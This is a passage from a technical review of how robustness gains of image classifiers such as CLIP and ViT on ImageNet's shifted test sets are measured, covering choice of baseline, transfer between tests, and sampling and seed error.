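| TPT | 1 caption | +2.25 | +2.59 | +6.90 | +3.08 | +1.85 |
| TPT | 80 captions | +0.64 | +1.57 | +4.88 | −0.59 | −0.30 |

Every gain is positive when measured against the single caption. Against 80 captions, the gains on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are smaller but still positive. CoOp's gains on the other three sets disappear, and CoCoOp gains less than 1 point on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. No method beats the 80-caption ensemble on ImageNet-R. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), which introduced CoCoOp, states that both learned-caption methods "clearly beat CLIP on all target datasets", but this is true only when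 CLIP uses a single caption.

The single caption is a reasonable baseline for some purposes. CoOp learns one caption, so comparing it with one hand-written caption shows whether learning a caption works better than writing one. The ensemble also involves some human tuning, because its designers chose the captions with ImageNet in mind. One of them is "a origami" followed by the class name, and ImageNet-R contains origami. Captions like this, which name a kind of rendition, may be why the ensemble helps most on ImageNet-R, where it scores 3.67 points higher than the single caption, compared with 1.02 on ImageNetV2.

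But anyone deciding whether to fine-tune CLIP can use the 80-caption ensemble with almost no extra work, so its score is the right baseline for that decision.

CoOp's gain on ImageNet-A looks much larger against a weaker baseline. CoOp scores 49.93%, which is 2.16 points above CLIP with one caption and about the same as CLIP with 80 captions (49.89%). *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* also trained a linear classifier on 16 images per class, which scored only 35.68%, or 14.25 points below CoOp.

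TPT's 4.88-point gain on ImageNet-A is the largest that remains, but some of it may come from using many crops of each image, which can raise accuracy on ImageNet-A by itself. Comparing TPT with a baseline that averages unmodified CLIP's predictions over the same high-confidence crops would isolate the benefit of the adjusted caption.

Some recent papers still use the single-caption baseline. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) credits TPT with an average improvement of 3.6% over CLIP. That is the average gain on the four shifted sets over CLIP with one caption. Over CLIP with 80 captions, the gain is 1.4 points. *MSGCoOp* (2025), which describes a newer learned-caption method, lists the same scores for untouched CLIP as the CoOp paper, averaging 57.17% on the four sets. CLIP with 80 captions averages 59.42%, above the 59.28% that *MSGCoOp* lists for CoOp.

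Different teams get nearly the same scores for ViT-B/16 when they use the same captions. On ImageNet-A, the two single-caption measurements of the model before fine-tuning are 47.77% and 47.87%, while several other papers report between 49.8% and 50.1%. A paper with a baseline near 48% therefore probably used one caption.

### TuneCLIP

In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to improve CLIP models in general rather than for one task. They continue training on 12 million image-text pairs from the web instead of ImageNet's labelled photographs. Simply resuming training lowers accuracy in the first epoch. They attribute this drop to the optimizer, which uses running averages of past gradients to update the model's weights. These averages are missing or inaccurate when training resumes.

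Their method, TuneCLIP, first spends five epochs estimating these averages with the weights frozen, then trains for five epochs with a modified contrastive objective. This objective stops pushing an image away from another image's caption once the correct caption leads by a set margin, because the other caption may also describe the image quite well.

The paper's tables report results for the untouched models and for several ordinary ways of continuing training. The table below includes one of these, the standard OpenCLIP procedure, for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and Google's SigLIP model of the same design.

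| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, untouched | 68.34% | 61.88% | 49.95% | 77.70% | 48.24% | 55.31% |
| OpenAI, ordinary training | 65.10% | 58.19% | 41.57% | 73.23% | 46.15% | 56.67% |
| OpenAI, TuneCLIP | 70.57% | 64.11% | 48.10% | 77.86% | 51.16% | 57.08% |
| SigLIP, untouched | 76.04% | 68.93% | 45.41% | 90.30% | 67.92% | 55.09% |
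| SigLIP, ordinary training | 59.50% | 51.00% | 22.73% | 58.27% | 10.42% | 40.08% |
| SigLIP, TuneCLIP | 76.41% | 69.02% | 50.10% | 88.33% | 65.78% | 67.93% |

For the OpenAI model, TuneCLIP scores 6.5 points higher than ordinary training on ImageNet-A but 1.9 lower than the untouched model. On ImageNet-Sketch it scores 5.0 points higher than ordinary training and 2.9 higher than the untouched model, so TuneCLIP did improve the model on that test. ImageNetV2 accuracy rises by 2.2 points, the same as on ImageNet and roughly the rise expected from the baseline curve.

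SigLIP is an extreme example. Ordinary training lowers its ImageNet-Sketch score from 67.92% to 10.42%, possibly because the settings were wrong for this model. Beating ordinary training by 55.4 points is therefore not much of an achievement for TuneCLIP, which still scores 2.1 points below the untouched model.

Mehta and colleagues also ran a more informative control on the OpenAI model, using their own objective without the first stage. This lowered the average score over ImageNet and six variants from 57.67% to 54.91%, while full TuneCLIP raised it to 59.36%. Including the first stage therefore added 4.45 points, of which 2.76 made up for the drop below the original score and 1.69 were a gain over it.

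TuneCLIP took 8.6 hours and ordinary training took 5.5. But running the ordinary methods for up to 15 epochs made little difference, so the extra time probably doesn't explain TuneCLIP's advantage. The data matters more. With a noisier set of web images, TuneCLIP's average gain over the untouched OpenAI model fell from 1.69 points to 0.01. Someone who compared TuneCLIP only with the untouched model would have credited the method with an improvement that also depended on well-filtered data.

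Averages can also hide where a gain comes from. SigLIP's headline gain is 2.46 points, averaged over ImageNet and the six variants. ObjectNet's score rose by 12.84 points, which accounts for 1.8 points of that average. The average gain across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is 0.17 points. The six variants also include ImageNet-O, for which accuracy is not a useful measure.

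SigLIP's starting score on ObjectNet is worth checking because it is slightly below the OpenAI model's, even though SigLIP is almost 8 points ahead on ImageNet. SigLIP also starts lower on ImageNet-A, so this could be a real weakness. But an evaluation setting poorly suited to SigLIP could produce the same pattern, and Google's published score would help show which explanation is right. The OpenAI model's ObjectNet score of 55.31% is also 2.3 points above the 53.0% that Wortsman and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16. The choice of class names could explain that difference, since they reported that it had an effect of this size.

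### Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) try to make classifiers already trained on ImageNet rely less on backgrounds. A language model lists visible features for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation program marks them in the training images. They then tune the classifier to base its predictions mainly on the marked areas and to keep its original predictions. The method uses only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes.

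One of the paper's tables compares the original ViT-B with two fine-tuned versions, one guided by these features and the other by the outline of the whole object.

| ViT-B | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 81.53% | 16.09% | 33.81% | 35.47% | 35.12% |
| Guided by object outlines | 80.25% | 24.12% | 35.95% | 36.01% | 41.70% |
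| Guided by features | 82.57% | 26.05% | 36.69% | 36.28% | 42.29% |

Here the gain on ImageNet-A is almost 10 points over the untouched model but only 1.9 over the closest alternative, the reverse of the pattern for weight averaging. Most of the improvement comes from something the two guided versions share, and the features add a little. The project page for *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes "massive gains" in robustness, which fits ImageNet-A and ObjectNet better than ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

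The tables don't include ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,500 images, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain required guidance. Some indirect evidence suggests that the guidance matters. In a separate experiment, removing the penalty for relying on unmarked areas lowered ImageNet-A accuracy from 24.11% to 19.14%. The gain on ImageNet-A was also about as large for classes absent from the tuning images as for those included, so extra training on particular classes is unlikely to explain it.

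General accuracy could also account for part of the gain. The guided model gained 1.04 points on ImageNet as a whole. Its gain on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes may have been smaller, but the baseline curve is so steep there that even a half-point gain would predict a rise of at least 4 points on ImageNet-A. Elisha and colleagues would need to report accuracy on those photographs to settle this.

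The paper also shows why both scores in a comparison must come from the same table. In the main results, ViT-B goes from 80.41% to 81.35% on ImageNet, a gain of 0.94 points. In the table above, it goes from 81.53% to 82.57%, a gain of 1.04. The gains are similar, but the starting scores differ by 1.12 points, more than either gain. Pairing the lower starting score with the higher final one would give a gain of 2.16 points, and pairing the other two would give a loss of 0.18. Random variation between tuning runs can't explain the different starting scores, since they were measured before tuning. The evaluation settings or the downloaded weights probably differed.

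The disagreement is much larger on ImageNet-R, where the tuned ViT-B gets 48.47% in the main results and 36.69% in the table above. The DINOv2 model's starting score of 17.52% on ImageNet-A also looks low, given the strong result its developers reported on that test. The use of a smaller version of DINOv2 might explain the low score, but including the published score for the exact version would make the result easier to trust.

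### What a results table needs

To let readers make all three comparisons, a results table should contain:

- the untouched model's score on every test, measured with the same code as the tuned model, with the developer's published score beside it;
- the score after ordinary tuning on the same images, with a similar amount of computing and an equally thorough search for good settings;
- the new method's score on each shifted set separately, as well as any average;
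- accuracy on the reference test set for the same classes as each shifted set, so that readers can compare the result with the baseline curve;
- the captions, class names, image size, cropping and number of candidate classes, which should be the same in every row.

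## Does a gain on one shifted test carry over to others?

A gain on one shifted test carries over mainly to tests that change the images in a similar way, so robustness looks more like several properties than one. For example, a model that improves on sketches usually improves on other renditions too, but it may do no better on unusual photographs, or even do worse.

### Four methods and six tests

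Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R as part of a wider comparison. They took four methods that earlier work had credited with improving robustness and tested each on several kinds of shift. The methods were larger models, self-attention (layers that help a network relate distant parts of an image), data augmentation and pre-training on more images. Besides ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, they used three new sets:

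- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shops and other businesses in 20 categories. The training pictures come from the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, all from a new camera system. Each test set changes only the year, the camera or the country.
- DeepFashion Remixed has pictures of clothing. Its eight test sets each change one thing, such as how much of the garment is hidden or how far the camera has zoomed in.
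- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes.

The first two sets have their own training images and don't change texture, so they can show whether a method helps with shifts other than texture. The table gives the paper's summary, described there as "highly simplified".

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Fashion | Storefronts |
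|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Helped | Helped | Helped | Helped | No clear help | Not tested |
| Self-attention | Helped | Helped | Helped | No clear help | No clear help | Not tested |
| Varied data augmentation | Helped | Helped | No clear help | Helped | No clear help | No clear help |
| Pre-training | Helped | Helped | Helped | No clear help | No clear help | Not tested |

No method helped on every test. On the storefronts, a standard ResNet-50 got 72.8% right under the training conditions. A different camera or year lowered that by at most 1.4 points, but accuracy fell to 43.3% in France. Repainting the training pictures in the textures of artworks added 5.4 points on ImageNet-R but lowered accuracy in France by 2.6 points. AugMix helped most in France, adding only 1.3 points. French shops differ from the North American ones in the training pictures in architecture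 and design, and varying texture apparently does little to prepare a classifier for those differences.

Whether pre-training helped on the fashion data depends on the standard used. On a measure for pictures with several labels, ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on ordinary test images and averaged 55.1 on the eight changed sets. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised both scores by 3.2 points. Its relative robustness was therefore positive, but the gap between the two scores stayed the same, and the summary lists this as no clear help. For ImageNet-A, the summary counts pre-training's plain gain in accuracy as help, so the standard isn't the same for every entry.

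### From synthetic damage to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues asked whether models that resist synthetic damage also resist natural shifts. For each model in their collection that had a robustness intervention or extra training data, they compared effective robustness on synthetic tests with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for pixel-level attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for only about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

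Those correlations use averages over many corruptions or attacks, so, as Taori and colleagues point out, they don't rule out a link between a particular synthetic shift and a particular natural one. When Taori and colleagues checked the synthetic tests separately, none consistently predicted natural robustness, but some did better than others. Robustness to pixel attacks correlated best with stable predictions across neighbouring video frames, while robustness to brightness changes or blur correlated better with robustness on sets such as ImageNetV2. But training on brightened or blurred images did not make models much more robust on those sets, so the link is probably not causal.

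The choice of ImageNetV2 may also have kept the correlations low. Most models' effective robustness on it is within a point or two of zero, and random error in the scores is about as large, which weakens any correlation. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural shifts, so noise in the ImageNetV2 scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Gains on a synthetic test did carry over to natural images in one case, Real Blurry Images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these real photographs, and that models ranked in much the same order on them as on ImageNet-C's simulated blur. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the real photographs from 41.3% to 48.3%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 75.8%, so the 7-point gain can't come from better general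 accuracy. The set is small, so differences of 2 or 3 points between models mean little, but this gain is larger.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Simulated blur resembles real blur, so training on distorted images helps classifiers handle real blur. The same training helps little on ImageNetV2 because its photographs are ordinary and mostly clear.

### Tuning on one shifted set and testing on the rest

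The clearest evidence on transfer after fine-tuning comes from Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*. They turned eight shifted sets into a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB, short for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark. The sets are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C, and Salvador's software-made ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing. The procedure is:

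1. Measure the original model on all eight sets.
2. Fine-tune it on one of them.
3. Measure the tuned model on the other seven.
4. Start again from the original model with the next set, until each set has served once for tuning.

If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the original model's accuracy on set $j$, and $A_i^{(j)}$ is its accuracy on that set after tuning on set $i$, the robustness improvement from tuning on set $i$ is

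$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right),$$

where $n$ is 8. This is the relative robustness of Taori and colleagues averaged over the seven other sets. Averaging it again over all eight choices of tuning set gives the mean robustness improvement, or mRI.

The next table shows how ordinary fine-tuning changed the accuracy, in percentage points, of a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet. Each row is one tuning set. The five middle columns show the natural shifts, and the last column shows the average change over all seven other sets.

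| Tuned on | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Average (RI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | | +10.2 | +3.9 | +1.2 | +4.1 | +2.9 |
| ImageNet-A | −5.8 | | −1.3 | −3.1 | +2.0 | −4.0 |
| ImageNet-R | −7.2 | +5.9 | | +18.7 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.5 | +2.3 | +21.1 | | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| ObjectNet | −4.2 | +9.9 | −1.7 | −2.9 | | −2.7 |
| ImageNet-C | −5.3 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −2.9 | −5.3 | +5.9 |

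(The paper gives two different starting scores for ObjectNet, 25.7% and 33.0%. The changes here use 33.0%, which matches its averages.)

The largest gains in the table come from tuning on one rendition set and testing on the other. ImageNet-R contains drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so some of that gain comes from test images the model had already seen. But tuning on either set also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Drawing by about 12 points, from 39.1% to 51.4% in one case and 50.8% in the other. The pictures in ImageNet-Drawing are converted ImageNet photographs, so shared images can't explain that gain. Training on one kind of drawing seems to help with another.

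Transfer also depends on direction. Tuning on ImageNet-R raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 5.9 points, while tuning on ImageNet-A slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A has a quarter as many images, which may partly explain the difference.

The losses on ImageNetV2 may come more from missing classes than from style. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, and a model tuned on those alone may lose accuracy on the other 800. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000, and tuning on it lowered the ImageNetV2 score by 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 for ImageNet-R.

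### The same test on web-trained models

Hwang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with models pre-trained on other data. They first fine-tuned each model on ImageNet to give it a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table shows the mRI of ViT-B/16 for four ways of tuning. The "soup" averages the weights of the original model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and two models tuned with penalties against forgetting.

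| Pre-training data | Ordinary tuning | Linear classifier | Weight averaging, half and half | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| ImageNet-21K, stronger augmentation | −5.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 | −16.0 |
| LAION-2B (2 billion pairs) | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 | −17.9 |

Before tuning, the LAION-2B model was the most accurate of the four, averaging about 61% on the eight shifted sets, compared with 43% for the model trained only on ImageNet. After ordinary tuning, the LAION-2B model's average fell to about 23%, while the ImageNet-only model's was about 44%.

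Tuning on ImageNet-R compares the LAION-2B model with the ImageNet-21K model test by test. Before tuning, the two models scored similarly on most of the photographic tests.

| Test | ImageNet-21K model | LAION-2B model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.5% → 73.8% | 85.5% → 47.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 74.0% → 63.7% | 75.6% → 36.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 43.2% → 33.9% | 41.5% → 7.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 43.2% → 52.4% | 55.4% → 29.5% |
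| ObjectNet | 48.4% → 42.5% | 51.1% → 19.4% |

Both models reached 99.8% accuracy on the ImageNet-R images used for tuning. The ImageNet-21K model also improved on sketches, but the LAION-2B model lost almost half its accuracy on them, even though the sketch test is the closest of these tests to the tuning images.

Hwang and colleagues found that the ImageNet-21K model started nearly as high but lost much less, so a higher starting score does not explain the large loss. The LAION-2B model also lost 28.9 points on ImageNet-A and 32.5 on ImageNet-R when they tuned it on the ordinary photographs of the ImageNet validation set, so tuning on drawings is not the cause either. Lower learning rates reduced the forgetting, but the loss was still much larger than the ImageNet-21K model's 5.5 points.

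CLIP's training method alone doesn't explain the collapse. Among smaller CLIP models, fine-tuned without the extra step on ImageNet, the average drop was 7.3 points after pre-training on 100 million LAION image-text pairs, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after 2 billion. The model pre-trained on the least data had the highest average after fine-tuning.

The size of the tuning set seems to matter most. When Hwang and colleagues tuned a LAION-2B model on small parts of ImageNet's training set, its accuracy fell sharply on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Larger parts did less damage. This fits the much milder losses that Wortsman and colleagues saw when they tuned CLIP on all of ImageNet. Hwang and colleagues say they don't know why extensive pre-training makes a model so fragile.

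Weight averaging offers less protection here than it does after tuning on ImageNet. An equal mix of the original and fine-tuned weights still scored 21.6 points below the original model on average. Keeping 90% of the original weights reduced the average loss to 2.4 points, but the researchers found that ratio by looking at the test results.

### What a pattern of gains suggests

Comparing scores on several tests can narrow down why a model improved. The next table shows gains in percentage points, based on results from Hendrycks and colleagues. "Ordinary photographs" means ImageNet validation images of ImageNet-R's 200 classes.

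| Starting model and change | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | −0.1 | +10.7 | +1.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | +0.1 | +9.6 | +1.3 |
| ResNet-50, pre-training on ImageNet-21K | +0.9 | +1.1 | +9.2 |
| ResNet-50, self-attention | +0.9 | +0.7 | +4.7 |
| ResNet-50, more layers (ResNet-152) | +1.1 | +5.2 | +3.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, pre-training on Instagram images | +2.1 | +33.3 | +35.2 |

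**Some models improve on renditions but stay flat on ImageNet-A.** DeepAugment with AugMix shows this pattern, with its rendition gain on ImageNet-R, and tuning on ImageNet-Sketch comes close to it. The pattern suggests that the model depends less on the textures and colours of photographs, but the new training data may simply have contained renditions or altered photographs that look like them. Gains on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are weaker confirmation than gains on two unrelated tests, because the two sets share images. A flat score on ImageNet-A can be a floor effect when the model starts near 2%, although ResNeXt-101 started at 10.2% and its gain was no larger.

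Pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised scores on ImageNet-A but not on renditions. Tuning on ObjectNet also raised scores on ImageNet-A, but it lowered them on renditions. A model with this pattern may have become better at finding objects in clutter or in front of unusual backgrounds. However, the same pattern could come from a small rise in general accuracy, larger images, tighter cropping or mistakes that merely differ from ResNet-50's.

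**Gains on every test** can come from a general improvement in robustness, but also from higher general accuracy, a change in evaluation settings or broad training data. The ResNeXt-101 in the last row, for example, had trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that Instagram has many renditions, and without seeing the pictures they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a real shift for that model. Comparing each gain with the baseline curve helps to separate general accuracy from the other explanations, but it doesn't show what was in the training data.

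An average over the tests hides this information. Tuning the ImageNet-only model on ImageNet-C produced an average gain of 5.9 points, the highest in the ImageNet-RIB table above, while accuracy fell on all five natural shifts. The whole gain came from ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, which rose by 26.0 and 31.1 points. Both sets, like ImageNet-C, consist of altered ImageNet validation photographs, so the model had already been tuned on versions of the same pictures.

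An average over five sets has the same weakness. If a model gains 20 points on one set and loses 4 on each of the other four, its average still rises by 0.8 points. Sets on which scores change a lot, such as ImageNet-A, can dominate the average even though every set has the same weight.

### When the old tests stop separating models

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers to test ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R is now a weak test for web-trained models. A replacement needs images that these models still often misclassify, and models may rank differently on it than on older tests. This happened on ImageNet-Hard, where an ImageNet-trained transformer beat the CLIP model used to filter the images.

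Testing on new images of the same few kinds would also miss other changes, such as the move from North American to French storefronts. Taori and colleagues likewise note that solving every natural shift in their own collection would still leave others that the tests don't capture.

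## Is the gain larger than chance, test-set selection and label errors could produce?

A gain of several points on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch is usually too large to be due to chance in which images the test contains. Gains of 1 or 2 points need more care, because a lucky training run, choosing settings by their test scores, or wrong labels can produce differences of that size.

### Sampling error

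A test set is one sample of the images its makers could have collected, and another sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. Suppose a model is right on a share $p$ of all such images, and the test contains $n$ of them, drawn independently. The standard error of the measured accuracy is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. For a model that gets half of ImageNet-A right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 7500}$, or 0.58 points, so the margin is about 1.1 points either way.

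| Test set | Images | 95% margin at 50% accuracy | 95% margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | ±1.1 points | ±0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | ±0.6 points | ±0.3 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | ±0.4 points | ±0.3 points |

The formula works less well for accuracies very close to 0% or 100%. Wortsman and colleagues plot Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come from the exact probabilities of getting a given number of images right.

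The margin for ImageNet-Sketch is probably a little too small, because the dataset includes flipped and rotated copies of images, which are not independent of the originals. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of copies. If half of the images were copies, and a classifier always got a copy and its original both right or both wrong, the margin at 50% accuracy would be 0.6 points instead of 0.4.

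### Comparing two models on the same images

If two models each have a margin of error of 1.1 points on ImageNet-A, treating their scores as independent gives a margin of about 1.6 points for the difference. That is usually too wide, because both models are tested on the same photographs, and if the test happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall.

A paired comparison looks only at the images on which one model is right and the other wrong. If tuning gains $b$ images and loses $c$, then

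$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired yes-or-no results, uses the same two counts.

For example, a gain of 1 point on ImageNet-A is 75 photographs. If fine-tuning corrects 200 errors and introduces 125 new ones, the standard error of the gain is 18 photographs, and the gain is more than four times that. If it corrects 1,600 and introduces 1,525, the standard error is 56 photographs, and chance could easily explain the gain.

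Papers rarely report how many photographs only one of the two models classified correctly, but the two accuracies limit that number. Averaging CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 77.7% to 79.9%, a gain of 165 photographs. The two models made about 1,670 and 1,510 mistakes. Even if they never missed the same photograph, they would differ on only 3,180, so the standard error of the gain is at most about 56 photographs. The gain is almost three times that, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

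### AlexNet on ImageNet-Sketch

The paper that introduced ImageNet-Sketch reports the counts. Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for five more epochs on the same photographs, with a penalty for relying on local patterns. A small side classifier predicts the class from each location in an early layer. They trained the network to make those predictions fail while still classifying the whole image correctly, which should force it to combine information from different parts of the picture.

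Accuracy on the sketches rose from 12.04% to 13.06%. The fourth count below follows from the size of the test set.

| | Tuned AlexNet right | Tuned AlexNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original AlexNet right | 5,025 | 1,098 |
| Original AlexNet wrong | 1,617 | about 43,150 |

The net gain is 519 sketches, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1617 + 1098}$, or about 52. A gain of ten standard errors is too large to be sampling noise. Even if every sketch in the test had a copy, the standard error would rise only to about 74. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of 106 instead of 52.

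Tuning changed the network's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong on 2,715 sketches, more than five times the net gain. The tuned network misclassified 18% of the sketches that the original had classified correctly.

Statistical significance also doesn't show that the penalty caused the gain. Wang and colleagues compare the tuned network with the original AlexNet, but don't report results for an AlexNet given five more epochs of ordinary training. The extra training alone might have produced some or all of the improvement. It might also have lowered the score, in which case the penalty's effect was larger than the measured gain.

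The comparison with other training methods is less decisive. HEX, an earlier method for reducing reliance on superficial patterns, reached 12.92% top-1 accuracy, about 70 sketches behind the penalised network. If HEX and the penalised network differed on as many sketches as the two AlexNets did, that lead would be only 1.4 standard errors. HEX was also slightly ahead on top-5 accuracy, with 26.54% against 26.27%.

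### Random seeds

Sampling error applies to one finished network. Retraining with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the training images, produces a different network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measured the effect by training 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet with identical settings.

Networks of equal quality still get different scores on a finite test, just as fair coins give different numbers of heads. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the networks misses image $i$, and their mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of their scores is

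$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Jordan subtracted this amount from the observed variance to estimate how much the networks' true accuracy varied. Its standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.071 on ImageNetV2, but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. With that much variation, a typical group of 50 networks includes two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than 1 point. Nobody knows why the differences are so much larger on shifted images. Close agreement between repeated runs on ImageNet is therefore no evidence that they agree on sketches.

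On ImageNet-Sketch, the difference between two single runs of this kind has a 95% margin of about 0.7 points from seeds alone. Fine-tuned models may vary less because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ImageNet over 50 fine-tuning runs, with about 0.5 points between the best and the worst.

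*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports results on the shifted sets for a ViT-B fine-tuned three times, each time with a different seed and a different selection of 500 classes for tuning.

| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 16.0% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Mean after tuning | 23.6% | 36.1% | 36.3% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

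All three gains are much larger than the variation between runs. This variation matters more when two tuning methods have similar scores. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, the model guided by visible features beat the one guided by object outlines by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A. If each method varied by 0.7 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1 point. That would make the 1.9-point lead borderline, but the gain of almost 10 points over the untouched model would still be far larger than the variation between runs.

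Three runs are enough to confirm a large gain but seldom a small one, because they give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. A 95% interval must extend 4.30 standard errors either way with three runs, compared with about 1.96 with many runs. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three variants of a model on a split of ImageNet-R. Their mean accuracies lie within 0.14 points of one another, but the interval for one of the differences runs from −1.8 to +1.7 points, so the paper is right not to conclude that the variants are equally good.

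### Choosing settings by their test scores

A researcher who tries several settings and reports the one with the best score on the shifted test has used the test labels to choose the model. Wortsman and colleagues show the effect for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px by reporting one row with the mixing coefficient fixed at $\alpha = 0.5$ and another with the best $\alpha$ for each test.

| | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
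|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| Fixed $\alpha = 0.5$ | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |
| Best $\alpha$ for each test | 90.3% | 65.0% | 72.1% | 81.0% |

Choosing $\alpha$ by the test score raises the gain over the untouched model from 2.2 points to 3.3 on ImageNet-A, and from 0.4 to 1.3 on ImageNet-R. The last row may not describe a single model, since each column can use a different $\alpha$.

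Part of such an improvement is real, because some values of $\alpha$ suit unusual photographs better, although a user without labelled examples of those photographs couldn't have found the best value. The rest of the improvement is luck. If ten tuned models were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score would on average be almost 0.8 points too high.

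Jordan tested how much of a lucky seed's lead carries over to other test images, using CIFAR-10, where training and test images are of the same kind. Jordan trained 60,000 networks that differed only in their seed and split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of the networks with the best scores on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. On a shifted test, where seeds make a real difference, more of the lead would probably carry over.

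Several alternatives avoid the problem:

- Fix the setting before looking at any shifted score, as with $\alpha = 0.5$.
- Choose the setting on half of the shifted images and report accuracy on the other half. For ImageNet-A this widens the margin from 1.1 to 1.6 points, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses every photograph.
- Choose on one shifted set and report the others. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are a poor pair for this, because they share drawings.
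- Report the scores for every setting, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.

Choosing by accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs is also fair, but as the learning-rate experiments showed, it may not find a robust model.

### Test-time adaptation

Picking settings with test labels is especially problematic for test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model or its predictions using the unlabelled test images. TPT, for example, tunes the caption for each image. These methods are meant for situations without labels, where settings couldn't be picked this way.

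*The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) critically examines these methods for vision-language models such as CLIP. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 23 methods on CLIP ViT-B/16 with shared code. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst learning rates was 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 points for TPS, which shifts the caption vectors directly. The table shows some of their main results.

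| | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 47.87% | 73.98% | 46.08% |
| TPT | 52.12% | 76.52% | 47.94% |
| ZERO | 56.08% | 76.67% | 47.72% |
| TPS | 58.44% | 79.30% | 50.28% |
| BCA | 56.08% | 75.25% | 35.81% |
| Panda | 48.28% | 74.22% | 46.59% |
| C-TPT | 46.81% | 71.66% | 43.97% |

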